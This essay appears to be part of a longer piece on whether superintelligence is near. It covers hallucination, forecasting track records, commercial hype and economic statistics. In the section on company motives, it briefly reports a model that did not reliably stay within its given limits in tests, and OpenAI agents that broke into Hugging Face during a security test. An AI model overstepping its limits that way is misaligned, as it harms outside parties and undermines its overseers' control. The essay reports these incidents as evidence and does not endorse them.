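AI systems also hallucinate, which means that they state falsehoods with confidence, and some people believe that mathematicians have proved this incurable. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli define a hallucination as any difference between a model's answer and the correct one. They then use a diagonal argument, a technique that dates back to the mathematician Georg Cantor:

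1. List all the language models of some kind, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and list all possible questions in the same way.
2. Invent a "correct" answer to question 1 that differs from M₁'s answer.
3. For question 2, invent one that differs from the answers of M₁ and M₂, and continue in this way down the list.
4. Every model is now wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but it establishes very little about real mistakes. It shows that for any such list of models, there is some set of correct answers that none of them fully reproduces. It does not show that models must get the questions people care about wrong, or that they must make errors often. The proof applies to any computable system, including human brains if a computer could in principle simulate them. It would also apply to a superintelligence running on a computer, so it can't be evidence that superintelligence isn't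 coming.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, is more informative about practice. It shows that a model trained only to predict text will tend to invent facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear there only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for that answer, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average.

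Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is not inevitable, although people sometimes cite their paper as a second proof that it is. A system that looked up answers in a database and declined every other question would never hallucinate. They propose that tests should penalise wrong answers. If an error loses three points and a correct answer earns one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Hallucination is thus partly a problem of incentives, which companies can change. A model that invented results nobody checked would still slow research.

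### Are language models a dead end?

Yann LeCun thinks the real problem is the kind of system companies are building, which such repairs don't change. In one argument, he applies the compounding calculation to text. A language model writes one token at a time, so if each token has some chance of making the answer wrong, the chance of a good answer shrinks exponentially with length. Models that reason before answering have weakened this argument because they can detect and correct their errors. They have written long correct proofs, which would be nearly impossible if errors were independent and permanent.

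LeCun also argues that text lacks much of the information children get through their eyes. He estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old had taken in about fifty times as much visual data as the biggest language models had read in text. He thinks children learn how the physical world works from this data, and that intelligence requires this kind of world model, along with lasting memory and the ability to plan. He proposes training systems on video and other sensory data to predict, in abstract terms, what will happen next, rather than every word or pixel.

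Some of the evidence fits his view. The best models make most of their elementary mistakes with pictures, and more reasoning in words helps comparatively little. GPT-6 Astra's descriptions of unfamiliar games are evidence against it, since they are world models in a modest sense, but a small game with fixed rules is much simpler than a kitchen.

Even if LeCun is right, language models that never reach human-level intelligence might still do enough of the research to discover what should replace them, so an explosion might not have to wait for people to find the alternative. This depends on whether the models could find a new paradigm. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI who is quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, suspects that new paradigms are what an automated researcher would be worst at finding. If so, AI might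 speed up the rest of the field but not the search for a replacement.

### Weaknesses that would delay an explosion

Whether a weakness delays superintelligence depends on whether it blocks AI research and whether it resists current methods. Models may keep misreading pictures under current methods, but this blocks little AI research, because a program can give the model the numbers behind a graph. Alberto points out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model by itself, at a time when Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Unreliability over long tasks clearly does block research, but better training and checking have been reducing it.

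Slow learning from scarce experience is the most likely to meet both conditions. Reed argues that AI research depends on many skills that people acquire only in practice, such as designing experiments, coordinating projects and running very large computing clusters. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has done yet. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He thinks such obstacles could lengthen a takeoff by several years.

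Tom Davidson replies that a better learning algorithm would remove most of the need for data. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice that self-driving cars have needed, so it must be possible to learn far more efficiently. Davidson expects automated researchers to find such an algorithm fairly quickly, and expects it to transfer from one field to another. But the teenager's example doesn't show how long it would take to reproduce that efficiency in a machine.

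Reed's chip factory is also a better example for hardware than for software. Software researchers leave code, logs and results that a model can learn from, and many of their experiments can run without anyone present. But Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments for AI companies, told Transformer that even there the work depends heavily on scarce human experts and that rushing it produces "slop". If models continue to need that much expert help to learn each new research skill, progress will still be limited by how fast people can work. Davidson's view would gain support if models began to learn unfamiliar kinds of research from a handful of examples.

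## Do failed predictions and commercial hype discredit today's forecasts?

We can only forecast whether AI will soon learn research skills from a few examples, and AI forecasters have a poor reputation. Researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s. Critics add that belief in superintelligence resembles a religion, and that companies encourage it because they have products and shares to sell. These arguments are about the forecasters, not the technology, so they matter most when we have no evidence beyond the forecasters' word.

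### Always twenty years away

Critics most often quote a prediction by Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". The line is usually dated to 1965, when it appeared in one of his books, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) traces it to 1960. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in work that involved rough physical surroundings, face-to-face service or certain kinds of problem solving. His forecast was therefore less extreme than the quotation suggests, but it was still wrong by decades.

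I. J. Good, who first described an intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that it would happen in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. A popular quotation from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky is less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that he expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article made at least one factual error, giving Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

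Not everyone agreed with the pioneers. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and the largest group, 42%, correctly thought it would take more than 50.

Funding fell when the early promises failed. The American government cancelled its support for machine translation after a critical report in 1966, and a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to stop funding AI at all but two universities. Researchers call such slumps AI winters. A second winter followed the boom of the 1980s, when companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow task such as configuring an order for computers. Muehlhauser concludes that this boom was mainly about profitable narrow programs. The collection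 of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, so hardly anyone was publicly claiming during those two decades that AI was twenty years away.

### Counting the predictions

Much of the statistical support for the slogan comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their database contained 257 statements about AI, 95 of which gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these looked much like the rest. They found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to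 save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging finding was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions, which suggested that expertise added nothing. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the column thought to identify experts recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

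Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and counted the predictions that fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. The samples are small, but forecasts do seem to vary with expertise. People who expect general AI soon may also be more likely to choose to work on it.

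The database had other problems. According to *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey averages and statements that were not about general AI, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. The group also found that people who volunteer predictions in public give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys, possibly because someone who expects AI in 2090 has little reason to announce it.

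A forecaster can reasonably keep predicting for decades that human-level AI is twenty years away. Suppose it needs one breakthrough, which has a 3.4% chance of arriving each year. The chance that the breakthrough has not arrived after twenty years is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so a careful forecaster would have given a median of twenty years in 1965, in 1985 and again in 2005. Sixty years without the breakthrough would have a probability of about one in eight, which would be bad luck but would not show that the forecaster had reasoned badly.

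A forecast that extends a measured trend is different because its date should stay roughly the same as the years pass. If the date keeps receding, something is wrong with the method. The AI Futures Project's recent forecasts have moved both ways. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one *AI 2027* author moved his median date for AGI from 2032 to 2031, then to 2033, then to 2035, between December 2024 and November 2025. In 2026 the group moved its dates sharply earlier. These dates have not receded by a year every year, but anyone who revises a date that much in two years should not be very confident in the latest one.

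### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a better comparison than the promises of the 1960s, because engineers already had impressive prototypes when they predicted when the cars would be ready. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, said his team was determined that his eleven-year-old son would not need a driving licence four and a half years later. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. All three missed their dates, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in 2024.

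The technology did arrive, however. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 it was also operating in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and it expanded to more cities in 2026. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary way to travel in parts of some American cities, but they are still absent from most of the world's roads.

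How late the forecasters were depends on what they were forecasting. Urmson's goal was about five years away, and after ten years people could hail driverless cars in a handful of cities. If automated AI research also took about twice as long as forecast, a prediction made in 2026 for 2028 would come true in 2030, which is still near-term. But if success means that most teenagers don't need a licence, the delay is much longer and has not ended. AI research is more like the limited service in a few cities, since a takeoff could begin inside one company.

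### Predictions that were too cautious

Sceptics have also made famously wrong predictions. In October 1903, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford was right about the methods of his day, which used far more energy than they released, but his reasons did not apply to fission, which nobody had discovered yet. Sceptics who infer from the weaknesses of today's language models that no AI will soon automate research risk making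 the same mistake, because a new method might not share those weaknesses.

Underestimates of AI are also common. Most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. In a review quoted in a reader comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's article, Scott Alexander wrote that the researcher Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast predicted the growth in AI spending fairly well but assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Although her model was elaborate, that one error was enough to make its predicted date wrong.

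The Forecasting Research Institute, whose panel gives some of the latest dates for AGI, has found the same tendency among its own forecasters. Its paper *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three earlier benchmarks, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Their median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, were also too low, and the Institute concluded from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best system to solve at least 60% of those problems by 2030. The low forecasts give some reason to doubt the Institute's date of 2050 for AGI, but less than they might suggest, because forecasters can be wrong about a programming test and still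 be right that most jobs involve much more than such tests measure.

### Keeping a fair score

Lists of famous mistakes cannot show whether optimists or sceptics make better predictions. People remember Rutherford's prediction because he was eminent, emphatic and soon proved wrong, but they have forgotten thousands of sceptics who were right about inventions that failed. People still quote Simon for similar reasons.

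A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* is fairer because it starts from a list of tasks for which AI researchers had predicted dates. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2026, but it could do so in 2021. They also expected it to beat the best Angry Birds players in 2020 and to fold laundry as well as a person by mid-2021, but it had done neither when Asterisk compiled the table.

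Most long-range forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that they are often too vague to judge and rarely include probabilities. Scoring them fairly would require precise questions, probabilities recorded in advance, and a record of every forecast, including the dull ones. It would also require a comparison with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, because a forecaster who can't beat that has added nothing. Probabilities matter because a forecaster who gives each of ten events a 30% chance has done well if three of them happen, though a critic could cite those three as events the forecaster wrongly called unlikely.

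One survey met several of these conditions. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
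| Cybench (computer security problems) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters were a biased sample. Most heard of the survey through AI Digest, a newsletter and website about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, their forecasts were close on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, and they underestimated revenue by almost half. An outdated starting figure for OpenAI explains some of the revenue error, but not most of it.

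Forecasters who believed in early dates were about as accurate as everyone else. Those who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance. This limits what a good one-year record can prove. Two forecasters can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will take over research, because they disagree about how much the scores mean. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 settled questions from an older set of forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus. The analysis found only weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

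Forecasters who wrote detailed scenarios have mixed records too. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo described how AI might develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges him to have been right about nearly everything, though Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also worked with him on *AI 2027*. Among the misses Alexander lists, American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory at the board game Diplomacy came sooner than Kokotajlo had predicted, and a surge of AI propaganda never came. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fall behind, as clearly wrong.

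*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than actually occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual pace at 65% of the scenario's. They averaged the results by category because nearly half of the individual predictions were about computing power; counting every prediction equally gives 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, its takeoff would begin in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. Grading their own work may have made them lenient, but they published the spreadsheet, so others can check it. Because a single surge or slump in AI progress can make many such predictions right or wrong at once, fifteen correct forecasts from one year are much weaker evidence of skill than fifteen from separate decades.

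### Does it resemble a cult?

In a talk on Idle Words, Maciej Cegłowski thinks belief in superintelligence deserves the same reaction as a cult. He imagines people in robes coming to your door to tell you that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. After an hour you can find no fault in their case, but they live on a remote compound and speak in unison, and you know from experience that you are dealing with a cult. He sees similar signs among believers in superintelligence. They await a being with the powers of God, which will be either benevolent or the Devil. They feel that nothing else is as urgent, they hope for immortality, and they need money. An essay in Persuasion adds that everyone already knows the story of machines escaping human control because it is so common in science fiction.

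These resemblances are a good reason to give little weight to how many people believe in superintelligence, because an idea that promises immortality or makes an exciting film will attract believers whether or not it is true. For the same reason, their enthusiasm is not evidence against it. Matthew Gray pointed out in his reply for MIRI that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick. Telling them apart requires looking at the arguments and the results.

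Gray's main objection is that anyone who relied on the outside view would reject every first success. They would have bet against the Wright brothers. They would also have dismissed Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose high-yielding wheat helped prevent famines, if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives. These examples show that an outlandish prediction can be true, but most people who predict they will save a billion lives are wrong, so the outside view is still a reasonable place to start.

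How believers respond to a failed prediction is more informative than how they dress. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, some of them decided that the prophecy had been fulfilled in heaven, where nobody could check. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, published numerical forecasts that could be proved wrong, reported that progress had been slower than predicted, and moved its dates later. Musk announced that superintelligence has already arrived without offering a way to test the claim, which is much closer to how those Millerites responded.

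Some early believers have also been right about a lot. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits he once thought they were making a bad bet by devoting their careers to AI. They included Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their success confirms that AI would matter enormously, which few people believed at the time, but not that an explosion is coming. The examples are also selective, because Matthews names people whose bets paid off.

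### Are the companies just selling?

An opinion piece on the technology news site ITWeb explains how talk of superintelligence can serve AI companies. If customers think AI is unstoppable, they will hurry to adopt it, and questions about cost will sound like resistance to progress. Companies that claim extraordinary powers for their products can present themselves as the only ones qualified to advise governments on regulating those products. Companies first asked for money on the grounds that AI would bring abundance, and they now cite its dangers as another reason to fund them.

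The sums make this plausible. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Few investors would accept that valuation if they expected OpenAI to produce only slightly better chatbots.

Commercial interest can't explain where the idea came from, because Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, when nobody had anything like it to sell. Hype also doesn't easily explain AI companies' revenue, which by the end of 2025 was almost twice what even the enthusiasts in Epoch AI's survey had predicted. Customers may overpay for a fashionable product, but most of them were buying help with code or documents. The revenue is therefore evidence that AI is useful, not that an intelligence explosion is near.

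Some of the companies' behaviour seems bad for sales. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. A company that only wanted to impress customers would more likely have released the model.

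A cynic can reply that calling a product "too dangerous to release" makes it sound impressive. OpenAI used similar language in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards. It released the full version nine months later. The 2026 delays were also short, since OpenAI has already released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Ordinary caution after a security failure explains the pauses better than heroism or marketing does. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face made the attack public before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so the attack can hardly have been a publicity stunt. Any company would want to stop and investigate after that, if only to avoid lawsuits. The pauses are therefore good evidence that OpenAI had trouble controlling its systems, but weak evidence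 about superintelligence. ITWeb similarly says that such incidents may result from excessive permissions, exposed passwords and poor supervision.

Sceptics can have interests too. Yann LeCun, who considers language models a dead end, left Meta to found a company to develop an alternative. Commentators who have built an audience by disputing claims about AI would lose some of that audience if they changed their minds. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to say that the dangers are remote. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project have no AI model to sell, but they depend on donors and public attention.

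### When motive matters

An interested party's claim is weak evidence when that party would probably make it whether or not it was true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company close to automating its research has a 95% chance of announcing "strong progress", and a company that is not close has an 80% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so the announcement should raise a 20% estimate that the company is close to only about 23%. People who treat hype as a sign that nothing is happening mistakenly lower their estimate.

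Now suppose independent researchers examine the company's work, and would confirm the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. Their confirmation would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and raise the same 20% estimate to about 69%. The company's motives would then matter only if they affected the check, for instance if the company chose which records the researchers saw or, as Anthropic did with METR's report, which evidence they could publish.

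Outsiders can verify a public model's benchmark score by running the test themselves, so it hardly matters who announced it, but they can't yet verify a company's claim about how much AI speeds up its own research.

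## If AI is so capable, why has the economy changed so little?

Outsiders can look for AI's effects in government economic statistics, without relying on AI companies' claims. A sceptic may ask why most people still have the same jobs and roughly the same pay if machines can now out-think them.

### The unchanged world

Noah Smith described the puzzle on Noahpinion in July 2026, just after an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. Smith thinks people have invented machines smarter than themselves, yet people still commute, sit at computers and collect their pay as before. He quotes Ruxandra Teslo, who finds the world "weirdly unchanged". She heard someone at a conference say that a few years ago he would have expected AI this good to bring much faster growth. Smith also quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence has arrived and turned out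 to be "kind of incremental".

Sosin's test is to talk to Anthropic's Fable 5 for an hour, then to your ten smartest friends, and ask which is smarter. A system could seem smarter in an hour's conversation and still fail at a week of errands or a long research project, so passing this test does not make it superintelligent in the sense used here. The lack of economic change so far is therefore evidence about the effects of today's AI, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

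Teslo blames governance and other frictions for the slow change, but other writers suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. François Chollet compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes hardly any difference. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chance limits how well anyone can predict events such as elections, and that trained people are already near that limit. Smith adds that in chaotic systems, a tiny error in measuring the present grows into a huge error in predicting the future. If the error grows tenfold every five days, measurements ten times as accurate would extend a forecast by five days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate by only fifteen.

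Such limits might keep a superintelligence from predicting elections or running an economy perfectly, but AI research requires neither. Sosin himself says reasoning achieves the most in fields like coding and mathematics, where people can check the answers, and AI research uses a lot of both. Smith points out that even if machines never become much cleverer than the cleverest people, companies can run more of them by building more data centres, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate.

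### What the figures show

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that had rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% at the start of October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

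Comparisons over longer periods are risky because the Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025. It then asked about use in any business function, and by February 2026 about 30% said yes. Much of the increase probably comes from the new wording. Because of an executive order, since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The survey also measures how many firms use AI, not how much they use it, so a shop that asked a chatbot to write one advertisement counts the same as a bank that reorganised a department around AI.

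Other surveys give very different numbers. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 86% used AI, but only 18% of the users had fully integrated it into their main operations, and 84% said it had not changed the size of their workforce. Ambitious owners are probably more likely to join such a programme, so the sample isn't typical.

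Firms that use AI mostly report small effects. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They gave these opinions before most of 2026's progress in AI, and an executive could easily overlook a gain of 1%.

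The official statistics show no sudden change either. Output per hour in American business rose by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). At that rate, output per hour would double in about 33 years. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a faster annualised rate for the latest quarter alone, but quarterly rates fluctuate, and this one is preliminary. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI may have contributed to this, but the period began three years before ChatGPT came out.

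American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4%, partly because people left the workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). One month of such volatile figures proves little. In a podcast with Mounk, Luis Garicano says the statistics show no large fall in the number of translators, customer-service agents or programmers, occupations that had seemed most exposed to AI. Young workers may be an exception. Garicano mentions a paper by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that was starting to find falls in employment among junior staff in more exposed work, though he says economists are still debating whether the pandemic contributed.

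So far the effect of AI is easiest to see in construction, where data centres are going up faster than AI is changing work elsewhere. The Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026) reports that spending on building American data centres reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier.

### From a model to a reorganised workplace

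Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" explains the delay by dividing the process into stages. Narayanan went through them in a July 2026 lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), using software engineering as his example:

1. Researchers improve the models.
2. Companies turn the models into products, such as coding agents.
3. Early users learn through trial and error what the products are good for.
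4. Organisations, jobs and laws adapt to the technology.

Narayanan says the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software. He speculates that businesses might eventually make their own programs instead of buying them, and no longer need software companies. Someone who judges AI by its effects today is seeing the results of the first three stages.

He says the framework is right "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and his example is recursive self-improvement. The framework describes what to expect if there is no intelligence explosion, so it can't be used to show that there won't be one. Narayanan separately claims that no achievement inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

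Narayanan's historical example is the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they gave machines their own motors and rearranged the factory around the flow of work, which also meant changing how they trained and hired people. He puts the delay at 40 years.

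The economic historian Paul David had drawn a similar lesson in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison opened his first power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, partly because many owners had working steam equipment that made little sense to scrap. Manufacturing productivity then grew rapidly in the 1920s, so electricity's small role in the factories of 1900 was a poor guide to its later importance.

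The comparison with AI holds only where the same causes of delay apply. Businesses can use AI on computers they already own, which removes one of the largest obstacles David described. They still have to change jobs, procedures and contracts, and a more capable AI could help them plan those changes but not make everyone agree to them. New companies can avoid much of this by organising themselves around AI from the start, as new factories did with electricity. Anthropic is an extreme case. Its annual revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and the company says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September. Surging demand explains much of the rise in revenue, but AI companies, where an explosion would start, have clearly adapted to AI faster than most.

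### Weak links

Even an organisation eager to change is limited by the parts of its work that don't speed up, as Thorstad described for algorithms. If AI eliminates eight weeks of a ten-week process, two weeks remain, so the process runs at most five times as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *f*).

Garicano points out that AI could invent any number of compounds to treat cancer, but each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve (invented figures), designing it instantly makes the whole process only 1.25 times as fast. Similarly, if radiologists spend only 30% of their time looking at scans, as Garicano says, AI that read every scan instantly would let them do at most about 1.4 times as much work.

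Better AI can bring large benefits even when it can't remove a bottleneck. Clinical trials, for example, limit how fast each new drug reaches patients, but most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs, even though each would take just as long as before.

Many weak links have nothing to do with intelligence. Mounk recalls that in about 2018 Sam Altman pointed out of a hotel window and said robots would be building houses there within three to five years. They didn't, and Mounk says the main obstacles to construction are planning rules, permits and neighbours' objections. Readers who commented on Robin Hanson's argument, discussed below, mention trust as another obstacle. One says that if he used AI to make part of his company's software three times faster, his colleagues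 would probably reject the change because they hadn't had time to understand it. The gap between writing code and releasing software has the same cause.

### Do mathematics and coding carry over?

Hanson, an economist who was among the first to argue at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI risk, offered a different explanation on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2026. He suggested that AI has changed so few jobs because it is outstanding mainly at mathematics and coding. A country could do quite well by training all its students in mathematics and giving the best of them its most important jobs, since people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other hard things easily too. But it could not get rich by selling mathematical advice to the rest of the world, because there is far too little demand for it.

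The question is whether an AI that excels at mathematics is more like those students or more like the advice. If intelligence consists of a few general tricks for learning, an AI that masters them in one field should quickly pick up others. Hanson thinks it more likely depends on a large inherited library of methods, and that clever people mostly have better brain hardware, which runs the same library faster and more reliably. An AI without that library would have to learn each kind of work separately. He expects that even a runaway improvement in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through most of the economy.

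Hanson may well be right about most jobs, but an explosion needs AI to be good at AI research first, and AI research relies heavily on the two skills he grants. He says he doubts large near-term social effects even if AI is accelerating. He also has separate reasons to doubt the acceleration, such as that METR's doubling could be a one-off jump or the result of companies aiming for high scores on the measures. Still, he doesn't want policy to depend on his bet. He would make AI companies insure themselves for about $100 billion per disaster, so that high premiums would slow them down if insurers thought the risk was high.

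Hanson supports his case with programmers' total earnings, which he says should have risen noticeably if AI had greatly increased their productivity, but haven't. A reader replied that software engineers had recognised the value of coding agents only about a year earlier, and that companies had not yet been through an annual round of hiring and pay reviews. Hanson's prediction also assumes that customers will buy much more software when it gets cheaper. If they buy only a little more, or if AI companies collect most of the gains, programmers could become far more productive without earning more in total.

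### Has AI revenue levelled off?

Hanson also says that AI companies' revenue from customers has leveled off far below what would justify their spending. Revenue had not leveled off by the end of September 2026. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*, and it took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also grew quickly, while Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from more than 140% to about 47%, which is still very fast.

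| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the second quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Spending commitments, mostly for computing | About $895 billion | About $750 billion |

The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. The figure for OpenAI's loss comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

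The evidence for a plateau after September is better, but only for OpenAI. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Unnamed insiders mostly blamed the disappointing launch of GPT-6.2. Two months of flat revenue at one company isn't enough to show that demand for AI has peaked, since unhappy customers may have gone to a competitor.

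Hanson's point about spending is stronger. OpenAI's spending commitments equal 15 years of revenue at its current rate, and Anthropic's equal about 13. Both companies are betting that their revenue will grow several times over, which won't happen if AI remains useful mainly to programmers.

### The market's verdict

Some economists look for signs of an explosion in interest rates. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected either explosive growth or human extinction, long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have even less. Borrowers would then have to offer savers more. A standard formula for the real rate is

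*r* ≈ *ρ* + *δ* + *θg*

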